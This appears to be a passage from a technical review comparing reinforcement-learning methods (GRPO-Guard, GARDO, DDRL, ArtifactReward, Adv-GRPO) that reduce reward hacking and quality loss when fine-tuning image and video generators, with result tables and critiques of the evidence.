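GRPO-Guard adds the negative term back and multiplies the result by s, which leaves only Δμ · ε. It also divides each step's contribution by |Δt|, so no step dominates the update. This division reduced the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

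The table compares models after equal numbers of training steps. DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO, starts every image in a group from the same noise. The gold score is the average of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, each divided by the original model's score, so the original model scores 1.

| Generator | Reward | Method | Trained score | Gold score | ImageReward |
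|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| | | with GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| | OCR | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | | with GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| | | with GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| | OCR | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| | | with GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

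The original Stable Diffusion scored 1.06 on ImageReward, and the original FLUX.1-dev scored 1.01. GRPO-Guard prevented the measured loss in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion trained on GenEval, it prevented only about a third of the loss, and ImageReward barely improved.

The training curves for GenEval and OCR use PickScore as the gold score. As the trained score climbs, PickScore falls sharply without GRPO-Guard but stays much steadier with it. People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred the quality of GRPO-Guard's images to the baseline's.

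Part of GRPO-Guard's benefit may come from smaller updates. On Stable Diffusion, it used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate, though the rates are not directly comparable because GRPO-Guard also rescales the gradients. In a separate comparison on OCR, correcting the negative bias alone slowed the fall in the gold score, and evening out the steps slowed it further.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a flawed reward. If the detector gives higher scores to images with plain backgrounds, GRPO-Guard should still move the model towards plain backgrounds, but in smaller and more even steps.

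### Penalising only the suspicious images

A KL penalty is needed only for images that score higher than they deserve, argue He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*. Their method looks for such images by comparing the trained reward with Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. For each image, it computes

U = w(trained reward) − average of w(Aesthetic Score) and w(ImageReward)

where w is the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on that score. Suppose a picture of a sign beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on Aesthetic Score and 20% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which makes it suspicious. GARDO applies the penalty to the images with the highest U, about 10% of them, and lets the model learn freely from the rest.

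GARDO also replaces the reference model during training. In theory, training with an ordinary KL penalty leads towards the distribution

p*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(R(x) / β)

where R is the trained reward. Two images with the same reward therefore keep the proportions they had in the original model. If the original drew one correct layout a thousand times less often than another, it would stay a thousand times rarer, even though both earn full marks. To avoid this, GARDO copies the current model into the reference whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, and after 100 updates at the latest.

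He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with each method. HPSv3 is a newer human-preference score. Variety is the average DINOv3 distance between images generated from the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Method | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
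| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its variety bonus | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and kept much more image quality. But it also uses Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to choose which images to penalise, so they are not independent tests of that quality. HPSv3 is an independent test, and its score still fell below the original model's.

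The run with a KL penalty had the best HPSv3 score but reached only 0.81 on GenEval. It may have needed longer training, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with the penalty in the original Flow-GRPO experiments. The run also didn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When that standard deviation is 0.2, skipping the division makes the reward's effect on the model five times weaker, so the same KL weight β restrains training more.

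A second experiment gives stronger evidence that GARDO does more than save time. It used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the velocity directly instead of computing the probability of each step. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. With GARDO, it reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. However, variety was about a third below the original model in both cases, at 13.7 with the KL penalty and 14.6 with GARDO.

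A drawback of the moving reference is that the penalty limits how quickly the model departs from the original but not how far it goes, because GARDO resets the reference at least about 20 times in 2,000 updates. The longer OCR run is consistent with slow drift. Between steps 600 and 1,400, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while ImageReward fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51.

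### Using real images as the anchor

The usual KL penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over images that the trained model makes. A forward KL averages over images from the original model or from a dataset:

D_KL(p_data ‖ π_θ) = E[ log p_data(x) − log π_θ(x) ]

The earlier example of a model that draws eight layouts equally often shows the difference. Suppose the model also draws a malformed picture once in a million attempts. The table gives both divergences for two ways training could change the model.

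| After training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one layout almost always, and each of the other seven once in a million attempts | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Draws the malformed picture half the time, and the eight layouts equally often otherwise | 6.2 | 0.7 |

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that reverse KL fails in practice to prevent strange artifacts. In theory, it should prevent them better than forward KL, because it penalises the generator for producing unfamiliar images, while forward KL penalises it for no longer producing familiar ones.

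The KL penalty compares the trained and reference networks on noisy images from the trained model. As training continues, these images become unlike the reference network's training data, so its predictions become unreliable. The difference at each step can also stay small while the whole sampling path drifts far. In a test on a video generator with a large penalty weight (β = 0.1), the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the videos later.

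Their method, DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning), needs no reference network during training. It adds the ordinary denoising loss on images from a dataset:

loss = ‖ε_θ(x̃ₜ, t, c) − ε‖² − (A / β) log π_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here x̃ₜ is a dataset image with noise ε added, ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise, xₜ comes from one of the model's own attempts, and A is the group advantage. Developers without a suitable dataset can generate one with the original model beforehand.

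Simply swapping one KL for the other would change the target distribution of training. Ye and colleagues prove that transforming the reward keeps the usual target, with the dataset in place of the reference model. The proof does not strictly cover their practical algorithm, which leaves out the transformation.

The largest experiments were on video. With a 2-billion-parameter generator and text prompts, DDRL raised the VideoAlign reward from 0.408 to 0.604. DanceGRPO reached 0.715, but in paired comparisons people preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points. They also preferred DDRL's videos to the original model's by 22.9 points. Ye and colleagues saw similar problems in image generation, where existing methods raised text accuracy by producing over-simplified pictures.

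*SHIFT* (2026), another method for video, also replaces the reference model with real data. Both methods depend on the dataset. If its pictures are dull or rarely show a dog to the right of a tie, the denoising loss pulls the model towards the same flaws. Anchoring the model to real data also doesn't separate images that deserve their high scores from images that exploit the scorer.

### A judge for malformed objects

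The usual scores often miss duplicated limbs and warped rackets, so Hong and colleagues built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, to detect them.

The reward comes from asking an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image has artifacts, rather than from training a new network. A program searched for a better wording of the question, using about 200 generated images labelled as clean or flawed. It started with a rough question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, a language model examined the wrong answers and suggested rewordings, and the program kept the ones that best separated clean from flawed images. One final version covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is p_no / (p_yes + p_no), where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the model answers "yes, there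 are artifacts" and "no, there are none".

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images and the flawed one higher in 39, with two ties. Its average was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best existing metric. The 0.80 is too high if the search for the question used some of the same images.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier runs with Janus-Pro. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE.

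| Original reward | 1B: realism, alone | 1B: realism, with ArtifactReward | 1B: aesthetics, alone | 1B: aesthetics, with ArtifactReward | 7B: realism, alone | 7B: realism, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.475 | 0.661 |

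The extra reward raised realism in every case. With Grounding DINO, the larger model's realism ended above the original model's 0.547, whereas without the extra reward it ended below. The smaller model's consistency with the prompt also rose, from 0.291 to 0.315 with Grounding DINO, so the gain in realism did not reduce alignment. With HPS, aesthetics fell, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

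Human ratings would show whether the pictures had really improved, since GPT-4o may miss the same defects as Qwen2.5-VL. The gains, like the other Janus-Pro results, may not carry over to diffusion and flow models.

### Reference images in the reward

Mao and colleagues compare the generator's images with high-quality reference images. In their full method, Adv-GRPO, the reward model is a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The generator gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its images as more like the references. The discriminator also keeps training on the generator's new images, so a trick that raised the reward earlier in training may stop working.

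OCR and GenEval rewards follow fixed rules, so they can't learn in this way. For these, Mao and colleagues use a simpler mixture:

R = λ R_rule + (1 − λ) sim(image, reference)

where sim is CLIP's measure of how similar two images are and λ sets the balance. A giant banner in place of a map would still earn the text reward but would lose points for not resembling a map.

With the OCR reward, this mixture matched the 0.91 text accuracy of Flow-GRPO without a penalty, and raters clearly preferred its aesthetics. They also judged that it matched the prompt better than the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 77.6% of comparisons. Mao and colleagues concede that its aesthetics were still slightly worse than the original's.

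They also tried using a discriminator built on DINOv2 as the only reward, with no alignment reward. It judges whole images and small patches without seeing the prompt. GenEval still rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69, and raters preferred the trained model's aesthetics to the original model's 72.4% of the time. These gains are much smaller than those from rewarding GenEval or OCR directly, but the pictures improved along with the scores.

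The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so the model learned partly by imitating it, an advantage that Flow-GRPO did not have. If Qwen-Image also got a prompt wrong, the model would be rewarded for making the same mistake.

### Why a learned judge can still be exploited

A judge is trained on a limited set of images, but reinforcement learning moves the generator towards whatever the judge scores highly, including images unlike any in that set. ArtifactReward's 39 wrong verdicts show that a judge can make errors that training could exploit. If the judge consistently overlooks one kind of defect, training won't discourage it, and if the judge gives higher scores to images with the defect, training will make it more common.

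Updating the judge helps, but a discriminator learns any difference between the reference and generated images, whether or not it matters for quality. Mao and colleagues showed this by deliberately using anime pictures as references, and the generator learned to draw in an anime style. If the references for "a photo of a dog" all happened to have blurred backgrounds, the generator could learn to blur backgrounds too.

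Pairwise rewards, as in Pref-GRPO, avoided the dark FLUX.1-dev pictures, but they don't correct a judge's consistent bias. He et al. also say that pairwise comparison works only with preference-based reward models and takes a lot of computation. A group of 24 images has 276 pairs to compare.

They propose leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead, which requires no extra computation. In the GenEval table above, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, far below the original's 9.70. Amplifying tiny differences therefore seems to explain little of the damage from detector rewards, as expected, because detector scores change in coarse steps.

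### Rewarding variety

GARDO's variety bonus uses the whole group of images because scoring them singly or in pairs can't reveal repetition across seeds. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's DINOv3 distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, so a correct image that resembles another gets a smaller advantage than an equally correct but unusual one. Negative advantages stay the same so that the model isn't rewarded for strange failures.

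As printed, the formula shrinks almost every positive advantage rather than adding a bonus, because it multiplies by distances between images of the same prompt, which are usually well below 1. The advantages of near-duplicates shrink most. Variety still increased in the GenEval run, from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original model's 21.8. He et al. appear to have measured this on DrawBench prompts, so the result does not show whether the repeated layouts on GenEval prompts went away.

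*iADD* (2026) compares a KL penalty with another method for preserving diversity, measuring diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. The penalty reduced reward hacking but gave a worse trade-off between reward and diversity than the new method. The rewards were a CLIP score and a measure of perspective, so the result may not carry over to detector-based rewards.

### Few comparisons with a well-tuned penalty

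Most of these methods compare well with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, the version that does the most damage. A developer choosing among these methods needs to know whether they also beat Flow-GRPO with the penalty.

| Method | Comparison with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| GRPO-Guard | none |
| GARDO | one value of β on GenEval and OCR, two on a counting task |
| DDRL | several values of β, tuned, on video |
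| Adv-GRPO | one run each for OCR and PickScore |

Only Ye and colleagues report careful tuning. They varied β, the learning rate and the length of training, and hacking persisted in their video generators. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the run with a penalty reached a text accuracy of only 0.80. Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 with a penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a closely related generator, so the lower accuracy may reflect a poor choice of β or too little training.

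GARDO's counting task shows how much the penalty lowers accuracy when training time is fixed. The model trained for 2,000 steps on drawing one to nine objects and was then tested on drawing ten. It succeeded 9% of the time with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. He and colleagues did not report picture quality for these models, so the experiment can't show which β best balanced accuracy and quality.

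A rough comparison is possible for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because three separate experiments reached 0.95 on GenEval and measured ImageReward.

| Method | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Prompts used for ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.87 | 1.03 | DrawBench |
| GARDO | 0.83 | 0.95 | DrawBench |
| GRPO-Guard, no KL penalty | 1.06 | 0.87 | PickScore prompts |

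The ordinary KL penalty does at least as well as the newer methods on this task. This ranking is tentative because the experiments differ in training length and, for GRPO-Guard, in the test prompts. GARDO's clearest advantage on this task is speed. GRPO-Guard could be combined with a KL penalty, since the two act on different parts of the update.
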